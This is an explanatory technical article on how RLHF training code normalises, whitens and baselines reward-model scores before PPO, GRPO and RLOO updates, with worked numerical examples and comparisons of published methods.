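# Reward normalisation and baselines in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how papers report them

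## What happens to a reward between the reward model and the policy update?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Before each update, training code usually shifts the score, rescales it, combines it with a penalty and compares it with an expected value. Each of these operations can change the size of the update that an answer produces, and some can change its direction.

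### From human comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model to imitate answers written by people. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a rebuild of an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, which used 116,722 human-written summaries for this stage.

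In the second stage, people choose between responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the choices. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward model score. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 92,858 comparisons. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training the Reddit system this way took a million responses.

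The usual loss for the reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it sets the probability of the human choice to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons:

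$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding some amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt has no effect. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same predicted preference as scores of 1 and 0, about 73%, while doubling them to 10 and 8 raises it to 88%. The comparisons therefore determine the spacing of the scores but not their zero point, which may differ from prompt to prompt. This matters when an algorithm compares scores across prompts.

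In practice, the zero point of a reward model's scores can shift between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained each reward model four times, changing only the random seed. For their 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average validation score was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 across seeds. The spread of scores within a model varied much less, averaging 1.36 with a standard deviation of 0.21 across seeds.

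Unlike learned scores, checkable rewards have a zero and a unit fixed by a rule, such as 1 for a correct mathematics answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### The objective and the update

Optimising the score alone tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the standard objective:

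$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.

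Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first of the OpenAI papers, gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, it holds the policy within the range of text where the reward model is reliable, and in their style tasks it kept the writing coherent. Two of the smallest policies that Huang and colleagues trained show what can happen when the policy gets too far away. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and they collected more reward than the other runs even after the penalty. Some of their summaries were sentences with the spaces taken out. Their win rate against human-written summaries, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, was below 20%. (A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or model, prefers one system's response to another's.)

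The algorithm that adjusts the policy follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the token written at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far they move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

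An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. Suppose every response to a prompt scores between 4 and 6. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled response more likely, even if it is a poor one, and the policy comes to favour better responses only after many samples. With a baseline of 5, updates immediately make responses that score above 5 more likely and those that score below 5 less likely.

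Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the algorithm of the early RLHF systems. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, and limits how far they can go. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

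With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in Huang and colleagues' work, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability is more than 1.2 times what it was. PPO takes its baseline from a value network, or critic, which is trained to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper behind the Reddit system, used a separate value network as large as the policy and initialised it from a copy of the reward model. PPO usually blends the observed rewards with the network's predictions through generalised advantage estimation, whose parameter $\lambda$ sets the mix. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward still to come minus the prediction. This setup needs a lot of memory. In *Lecture 4* of his course, Lambert counts four models in memory (policy, value network, reference model and reward model), or about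 56 gigabytes of weights if each has 7 billion parameters.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics training, does without the value network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, and it computes the advantage of response $i$ from the group's own statistics:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

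GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, whereas PPO gives each token its own. It keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio, but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. GRPO is also used outside mathematics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it brought that model closer to human preferences.

### One score, step by step

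A score can change at six points on its way to the update, in this order:

1. the reward model's output
2. clipping or squashing
3. addition of the KL penalty
4. whitening of the token rewards
5. subtraction of a baseline
6. normalisation of the advantages

Few systems do something to the reward at every point. The code that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper comes close, and ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* goes through it line by line. The table below follows a three-token response through that code. The score of 0.4 and the differences in log-probability between policy and reference model (−0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351) come from an example in the post. The KL coefficient of 0.15 is the code's starting value for its style tasks. The value network's prediction of 0.5 at every token is invented. The three tokens are treated as a whole training batch, which makes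 the effects of steps 4 and 6 much larger than usual.

| Stage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | none | none | 0.400 |
| KL penalty | +0.050 | +0.006 | −0.095 |
| Token reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| After reward whitening, mean kept | −0.416 | −0.745 | 1.522 |
| Sum of rewards from here to the end | 0.361 | 0.777 | 1.522 |
| Advantage, with a baseline of 0.5 | −0.139 | 0.277 | 1.022 |
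| After advantage normalisation | −1.094 | −0.229 | 1.323 |

A reward model of this kind produces a number at every token, but its training gives meaning only to the last one. In one response that Huang and colleagues print, the numbers begin at −4.87 and end at 0.65, so the response's score is 0.65. Before applying the KL penalty, developers often shift or rescale the score, usually to a chosen mean and spread. This step is called reward normalisation. Ziegler and colleagues used an affine change, multiplying the score by one constant and adding another, so that scores for the original language model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes only a shift, which gave the human-written summaries a mean score of 0.

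**Clipping and squashing.** Clipping a score means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit. Squashing means passing the score through a curve that flattens towards its ends, such as the $\sigma$ of the Bradley-Terry loss. Neither is an affine change, because both shrink some gaps between scores more than others. PPO's clipping is a separate operation that acts on probability ratios, not scores. Some systems also overwrite the score. In the 2019 experiments, a response without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed score of −1. Since scores had been normalised to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, this was one standard deviation below that model's average.

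**The KL penalty.** Up to this point there is one number per response. In PPO-style training the score now goes to the last token, $T$, and every token receives its own share of the penalty:

$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the table, the first two tokens are less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so the penalty term slightly raises their rewards, while it lowers the third token's reward by 0.095. (The blog post prints the example without the minus sign, which would reward drifting from the reference model.) REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler relative of PPO, sums the penalty over the whole response and subtracts it from the score, so there is still one number per response. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward.

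**Reward whitening.** This means rescaling the token rewards of a training batch, KL penalty included, to unit variance, with or without removing their mean. OpenAI's code subtracts the mean $m$, divides by the standard deviation $s$ and adds the mean back:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m.$$

Whitening can change the sign of individual token rewards even when it keeps the mean. In the example, $m$ is 0.120 and $s$ is 0.132, and the small positive rewards of the first two tokens become clearly negative. *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023) distinguishes reward normalisation, which is applied before the KL penalty is added, from whitening, which is applied after. Papers do not always make this distinction. Rescaling the score before adding the penalty changes the balance between the two, while dividing the finished token rewards by $s$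 scales both by the same factor.

**Subtracting a baseline.** For each token, PPO adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the response and subtracts the value network's prediction. The table does this with $\lambda = 1$ and gives later rewards full weight, as RLHF normally does. Methods without a value network take the baseline from the group, the set of responses sampled for the same prompt in one training step. Suppose the response that scored 0.4 is in a group with three others, which scored 1.0, 0.0 and −0.6, and ignore the KL penalty. The group mean is 0.2, so subtracting it gives an advantage of 0.2. RLOO uses a leave-one-out baseline, the mean of the other three scores, which is about 0.13 and gives an advantage of about 0.27. Lambert shows that in a group of $K$ responses the leave-one-out advantage is always $K/(K-1)$ times the group-mean advantage, or 4/3 times in this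 case.

Advantage normalisation, the last step, shifts and rescales the advantages to mean zero and unit variance over a set of samples, and the result depends heavily on which samples are used. PPO implementations typically use all the tokens in a batch or part of a batch, so many prompts share one divisor. GRPO uses the group of responses to a single prompt, so each prompt has its own divisor. In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.58, so the advantage of 0.2 becomes 0.34.

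Subtracting the mean advantage also acts as a second baseline. The second token in the table did better than the value network predicted, with an advantage of 0.277, but worse than the average token in the batch. Its advantage after normalisation is −0.229, so the update makes it less likely. Real batches are far larger (Huang and colleagues used 512 responses of up to 53 tokens). In a batch that size, if the value network's predictions are right on average, the mean advantage is close to zero and few advantages change sign. Early in training, when those predictions can be poor, the shift may be large.

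## How is the reward model's output normalised before training starts?

Human comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward model's scores, so developers usually set one before reinforcement learning begins by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the scores on some set of responses. Many systems also divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which sets the unit. Published methods differ mainly in whose responses they use to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and in whether these values stay fixed while the policy changes.

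The table below compares six methods. Three are from OpenAI and appear in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. Another is from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gives the calculation that Yin, Yang and colleagues consider usual in open-source PPO code. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) has a version that is recalculated for every batch.

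| Source | Normalised score | Responses that supply the statistics | Fixed during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | Samples from the original language model | Yes, for a given reward model |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | $r-\mu$ | Human-written reference summaries | Yes |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | $r-\mu$ | Demonstrations written by labellers | Yes |
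| *Llama 2* | $\mathrm{whiten}(\mathrm{logit}(R))$ | Not specified | Not specified |
| Yin and colleagues | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | A calibration set, such as the preference data | Yes |
| *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | The policy's current batch | No |

### Fixed constants

OpenAI's 2019 code gives the reward model two extra numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, and uses $g\,r + b$ as the score. In their walk-through of the code, Huang and colleagues describe how it finds them. It sets $g=1$ and $b=0$, draws prompts from the task's dataset, completes them with the original language model and scores the results. From the mean and standard deviation of those scores it computes

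$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the scores have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9, then $g$ is 0.53 and $b$ is −2.53, and a raw score of 6.7 becomes 1. The code calculates $g$ and $b$ once before training the reward model, when the reward model's last layer is still random, and again afterwards. Both times the responses come from the original model, which stays frozen, so the constants do not depend on how much the policy has changed.

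Ziegler and colleagues say they normalised the reward model's output to keep its scale consistent across training. This would have mattered most in the runs where they kept collecting human comparisons while the policy trained. In those runs, they trained the reward model before the first PPO episode and retrained it 19 more times, each time with a new random last layer. Among Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, changing only the seed could move the average score by more than the typical spread within one model. Without normalisation, the policy's rewards could have jumped at each of the 19 retrainings, making the value network's predictions wrong.

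*Learning to summarize from human feedback* drops the division. After training the reward model, its developers subtracted a single constant, the average score of the human-written summaries:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Huang and colleagues reproduced this step by scoring the human summaries in the supervised fine-tuning dataset and using the average score to set the bias of the reward model's last layer. A summary that scores 0 is then as good as the average human summary, according to the reward model.

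Shifting the scores doesn't change the gaps between them, so under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 1 still corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. After division by $\sigma$, a gap of 1 means one standard deviation, and the corresponding preference depends on the reward model. With the spreads that Huang and colleagues measured for their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, a gap of 1 would correspond to preferences of 80% and 87%, respectively. The division also changes the weight of the score relative to the KL penalty, as changing the KL coefficient would.

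*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applies the same kind of shift to InstructGPT's reward model, using demonstrations by hired labellers instead of reference summaries. The shift is possible because adding a constant to every reward leaves the reward model's loss unchanged. The constant was calculated on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, some from users of OpenAI's API and some written by labellers, while PPO used 31,000 prompts, all from the API.

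These prompts included requests for stories, questions, dialogue and summaries, and shifting every reward by the same constant cannot give each kind of task a mean of zero. If demonstrations average 2 on story prompts and −2 on factual questions, a mediocre story can receive a higher reward than an excellent answer. The baseline has to remove such differences.

A well-known later paper blurs this point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, describes earlier work as normalising rewards to an average of zero "for all $x$", which reads as a separate zero for every prompt. The three OpenAI papers describe a single average over the whole dataset. The difference matters for the reason that *Direct Preference Optimization* gives, which is lower variance. The variance of the rewards has two parts:

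$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes the differences in average reward between prompts. If the same constant is subtracted from every reward instead, the differences between rewards don't change. This can still make the policy's gradient less noisy, as can any other baseline.

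### Calibration sets in open-source code

According to Yin and colleagues, most open-source PPO code turns the score into a z-score, $(r-\mu)/\sigma$, before subtracting the KL penalty. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from a calibration set, such as the preference data used to train the reward model. They cite OpenRLHF, a popular training library, as an example. The library's paper, *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), lists reward normalisation among eleven PPO "tricks". The paper gives stability as the reason for normalising, and a command-line switch turns it on.

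The formula is the same as in OpenAI's 2019 code, but 0 here is the average score of the responses in the preference data, which often come from many models and sometimes from people. The starting policy's scores will average below 0 if its responses are worse than those in the data, and above 0 if they are better. Only calibrating on the starting policy's own samples guarantees that its average score is 0 when training begins.

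Yin and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal which statistics are taken from a calibration set. Their reward model scores each short segment of a response, not just the whole. They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with each of four treatments of these segment scores and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks judged by a language model. The figures are win rates adjusted for response length for AlpacaEval, plain win rates for Arena-Hard, and the judge's average scores for MT-Bench.

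| Statistics used to normalise segment scores | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments only | 20.3% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Mean and standard deviation that vary with position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

One z-score for all segments did slightly worse than no normalisation on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues explain this by the way responses are built. Opening phrases such as greetings tend to score low, so a global mean turns them into strongly negative rewards, and the policy learns to leave them out. Their remedy was to estimate the mean and standard deviation as functions of a segment's relative position $p$ in the response:

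$$\mathrm{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \mathrm{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

They fitted the four coefficients on 60,000 randomly drawn items of preference data. The experiment suggests that a single mean and standard deviation work badly when typical scores vary systematically, as they do here between the start and the end of a response. It does not test the usual case of one score per response, where position is irrelevant.

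Fixed constants also need to be kept after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses PPO's value network to guide text generation. This requires reward model scores on the same scale as the network's predictions. If the network learned from normalised scores and the constants are lost, the method has to use the network's prediction in place of the score.

### The logit in Llama 2

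Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with scores $R_h$ and $R_s$ between 0 and 1. *Llama 2* combines them in two steps:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde R_c = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big).$$

The logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, undoes the sigmoid that mapped the scores into the range from 0 to 1. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.15 into −1.73 and 0.9 into 2.20. Its effect is largest near the ends of the range, where the sigmoid compresses differences. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are only 0.01 apart, but their logits are 0.70 apart.

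Despite its name, the whitening in this formula is a form of reward normalisation, because it is applied before the KL penalty. Meta said it used whitening to improve stability and to balance the reward properly with the penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger models.

The formula doesn't specify whether the mean and standard deviation come from each batch of 512 responses or from a fixed set. It also doesn't specify whether the mean is added back after the division, as OpenAI's code does when whitening token rewards. In either case, scores from two different reward models appear to share one mean and one standard deviation, although nothing makes the two models' zero points match. If the statistics come from the batch, having more risky prompts in the batch can change the normalised reward of an ordinary, helpful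 answer.

### Statistics that move with the policy

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* standardises the scores of each batch of $B$ responses with that batch's own statistics:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} r_j, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(r_j-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

(The printed formula for $\hat\sigma$ also squares the score inside the bracket, presumably by mistake.) A normalised score of 0 now means that a response is average for the current policy. Suppose a response scores 2 and the standard deviation stays at 1. Early in training, the batch mean is 1 and the response's normalised score is +1. Later, the policy has improved, the batch mean is 3, and the same response gets −1. The average normalised score is 0 in every batch, so developers must also record the raw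 scores to see progress.

The standard deviation that rewards are divided by also changes. If the policy's responses become more alike and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25, a reward gap of 0.5 between two responses becomes 2 after normalisation instead of 0.5, while the KL penalty stays the same. Chance alone also typically shifts the batch mean by about 4% of a standard deviation in a batch of 512, and by 25% in a batch of 16.

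Running statistics reduce this noise by pooling batches. *DCPO* (2025), a method for training on checkable rewards, keeps a cumulative mean over all $i$ rounds in which a prompt has been used:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{total}} = \frac{1}{i}\big(\mu_{\mathrm{new}} + (i-1)\,\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\big).$$

By the tenth round, the newest responses count for only a tenth of the mean. If the policy keeps improving, the mean lags behind and most new responses score above it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains image generators, also tracks a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, and compares the effect to that of a value network.

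Some code divides the scores by a running standard deviation without subtracting a mean, which is often called reward scaling. This keeps the sign of every score but does not correct an arbitrary zero point. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tried combinations of such steps in PPO and found two that could converge: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalising and clipping only the rewards and advantages. It advises against mixing the two. These results concern the stability of training, not whether people preferred the responses.

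### Setting the zero point in the reward model's loss

Developers can also train the reward model to produce centred scores in the first place. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) does this for a reward model that judges mathematical reasoning, by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)^2,$$

where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. Scores of 5 and 4 now cost an extra $81\lambda$, whereas 0.5 and −0.5 cost nothing extra and predict the same preference. The loss is therefore no longer invariant to shifts, and it pulls the zero point towards the middle of each pair. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, this works prompt by prompt, which a single constant cannot do. It does not fix the unit: scores of 10 and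 −10 add no penalty either.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this kind of penalty as an implementation of a different formula:

$$r_{\mathrm{centered}}(y,q) = r(y,q) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y',q)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, and the subtracted term is the average score of the current policy's responses to it. That average changes as the policy learns, so the formula describes a baseline. The setting the guide names, `center_rewards_coefficient` in Hugging Face's TRL library, acts only while the reward model is being trained, so the zero point is fixed afterwards.

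### What is a fixed score of −1 worth?

The choice of zero point matters more when part of the reward is a fixed number than when every score shifts by the same amount, since a good baseline can often cancel out a uniform shift. In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and to style-task responses without a full stop in the right place. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, and they suspect that OpenAI's 2020 system did the same.

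The severity of this penalty depends on the other scores. If they have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a score of −1 lies $(-1-m)/s$ standard deviations from the mean. Under the 2019 normalisation, this value was −1 at the start of training. The next table shows what it would be for the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained, based on the models' scores on validation data. The last two columns show the value if the mean were lower or higher by its standard deviation across the four seeds.

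| Reward model | Mean score | Spread of scores | Position of −1 | With a lower mean | With a higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 | 1.66 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 | 1.36 | −1.4 | +0.3 | −3.2 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 | 1.91 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −3.8 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, changing the random seed could turn a severe penalty for responses that never end into a slight bonus. With the seed that gives the lower mean reward, such a response would score better than the average response that ends.

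Huang and colleagues do not say whether they measured these scores before or after shifting them to set the average score of the human summaries to 0, but it was probably before. At 2.8 billion parameters, the highest, average and lowest scores vary across seeds by about the same amount (2.45, 2.39 and 2.55), as they would if the whole distribution moved up or down from seed to seed. The shift should have removed most of that variation, so the table probably shows the variation that the shift is meant to remove, not the variation in their PPO runs.

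Even after the shift, −1 can be higher than the score of an ordinary summary. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues print several summaries with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The human summary scores −1.66, the supervised model's −3.42 and the PPO policy's 2.87. These scores probably include the shift, because if they were unshifted, the supervised model's ordinary summary would be below −3.02, the typical minimum on the validation data.

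On that post, an unfinished summary with a fixed score of −1 would score higher than both the human summary and the supervised model's. If the value network predicted −3.42 early in training, the unfinished summary would have an advantage of about +2.4, ignoring the KL penalty, and the update would make such summaries more likely. Once the policy typically scored 2.87, the same score of −1 would give an advantage of about −3.9. This is only one post, and Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries.

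Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of TRL's documentation, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score. The penalty then lowers the score by the same number of points wherever the zero point is. Its size relative to the spread of scores still differs between models. A deduction of 1 is 0.73 standard deviations for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.52 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The original score may also mean little, because Huang and colleagues' reward models learned to score responses only at the end-of-text token, which an unfinished response does not have.

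## When does rescaling the reward change the result?

Developers can often multiply every reward by a constant, or add a constant to it, without changing what the policy learns, if they adjust other settings to match. In *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, Jiacheng Liu argues that both operations are therefore unnecessary. The algebra holds under its assumptions, but real training code breaks several of them, and one common form of whitening can reward or punish a response for its length.

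### What the KL coefficient absorbs

Suppose that normalisation turns each score $r$ into $wr+b$, with $w>0$, and that the developer also multiplies the KL coefficient by $w$. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[wr+b] - w\beta\,\mathrm{KL} = w\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)+b,$$

and the policy that maximised the old objective also maximises the new one. (Liu's post prints the relation between the two coefficients the wrong way round, but the text around it describes the right adjustment.)

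The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, which proposes an alternative to PPO, derive the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence. Applied to whole responses, their result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The scores enter only through $r/\beta$. Adding a constant multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

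For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows the best policy for several combinations of scores and $\beta$.

| Scores of A, B and C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% |

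Halving both the scores and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ does not change the optimal policy, and neither does adding 5 to every score. Halving only the scores keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, just as doubling $\beta$ would.

A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. In their summarisation work, Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for all three model sizes, although their reward models' scores had different spreads. Dividing $\beta$ by the standard deviation of each reward model's scores on validation data gives 0.030 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.037 for the 2.8-billion one and 0.026 for the 6.9-billion one. By this measure, the penalty was about 40% stronger at 2.8 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion. Brown and colleagues also used 0.05, for both summaries and dialogue, with a different reward model for each task.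 They don't report the spread of either model's scores.

Comparisons between papers have the same problem. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models with a $\beta$ of 0.01, a fifth of Huang and colleagues' value, but it whitened the reward scores first. If whitening gave the scores unit variance, Huang and colleagues' penalty was only 2.6 to 3.7 times as strong per standard deviation of reward, depending on the model. Someone who copies a published $\beta$ but uses a new reward model changes the strength of the penalty, usually without knowing it.

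Some code adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which makes the starting value less important. Huang and colleagues print the rule from OpenAI's 2019 code. After each batch of $n$ responses, it sets

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)$$

for the style tasks. The training library verl offers both a fixed and an adaptive coefficient. If a developer halves the rewards, this rule can eventually halve $\beta$ too, but the limit of 0.2 means that it needs at least 35,000 responses or so. That is a brief phase in a run of a million responses and almost half of a run of 75,000, the length that Brown and colleagues used.

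### What the value network has to learn

Whitening scales the score and the KL penalty together, so $\beta$ can stay as it is. Each token reward $r_t$ becomes $wr_t+b$, and the reward still to come at token $t$ of a $T$-token response becomes

$$\tilde G_t = wG_t + (T-t+1)\,b.$$

If the value network's predictions change in the same way, the additions cancel and the advantage is $w$ times what it was. Advantage normalisation then removes the factor $w$. The value network's loss is a squared error, so it is multiplied by $w^2$, and Liu compensates by changing the coefficient of that loss.

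PPO usually sets $\lambda$ to about 0.95, whereas this derivation uses $\lambda=1$. With a lower $\lambda$, PPO builds the advantage from one-step errors,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and gives the error $k$ tokens later a weight of $\lambda^k$. Liu says in a footnote that the argument survives because everything is linear, and this is correct. The extra terms in $\delta_t$ are $b+(T-t)b-(T-t+1)b$, which is zero, so every one-step error is multiplied by $w$ whatever the value of $\lambda$.

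All of this assumes that the value network has already learned the new scale. Huang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are on the reward model's scale. Suppose it predicts 4 and the response scores 4.5, which gives an advantage of 0.5. If the developer halves the rewards but not the network's output, the advantage becomes 2.25 − 4 = −1.75 instead of 0.25. Advantage normalisation removes the part of this error that all tokens share, but some error remains if the network's predictions differ between prompts, because the error then differs too.

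A $\lambda$ below 1 also acts like a discount while the value network is untrained. If the network predicts 0 everywhere, as OpenAI's 2019 network did at the start, then with $\lambda = 0.95$ the first token of a 50-token response receives $0.95^{49}$, or 8%, of the final score. When Brown and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in their algorithm, 0.95 was close to the best value overall, but the algorithm sometimes learned faster near the start with higher values. Their value head began with random weights, so poor early predictions could plausibly explain this, though they did not test it.

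### Settings that stay behind

Training code contains other numbers whose effect depends on the size of the reward. The table lists what a developer would have to change after replacing every score $r$ with $wr+b$ in a system that normalises its advantages. The example values come from Huang and colleagues, except the deduction, which comes from an example command in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

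| Setting | Example | Equivalent after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05$w$ |
| Fixed score for an unfinished response | −1 | −$w$ + $b$ |
| Deduction for an unfinished response | 1.0 | 1.0$w$ |
| Limit on changes in the value prediction | 0.2 | 0.2$w$ |
| Coefficient of the value loss | 0.1 | 0.1/$w^2$ |

Penalties for unfinished responses affect what the policy should learn. Halving the scores and $\beta$ but leaving the penalty at 1.0 doubles the penalty's relative size. The same applies to the fixed amount that Brown and colleagues subtract from any response that reaches the maximum length.

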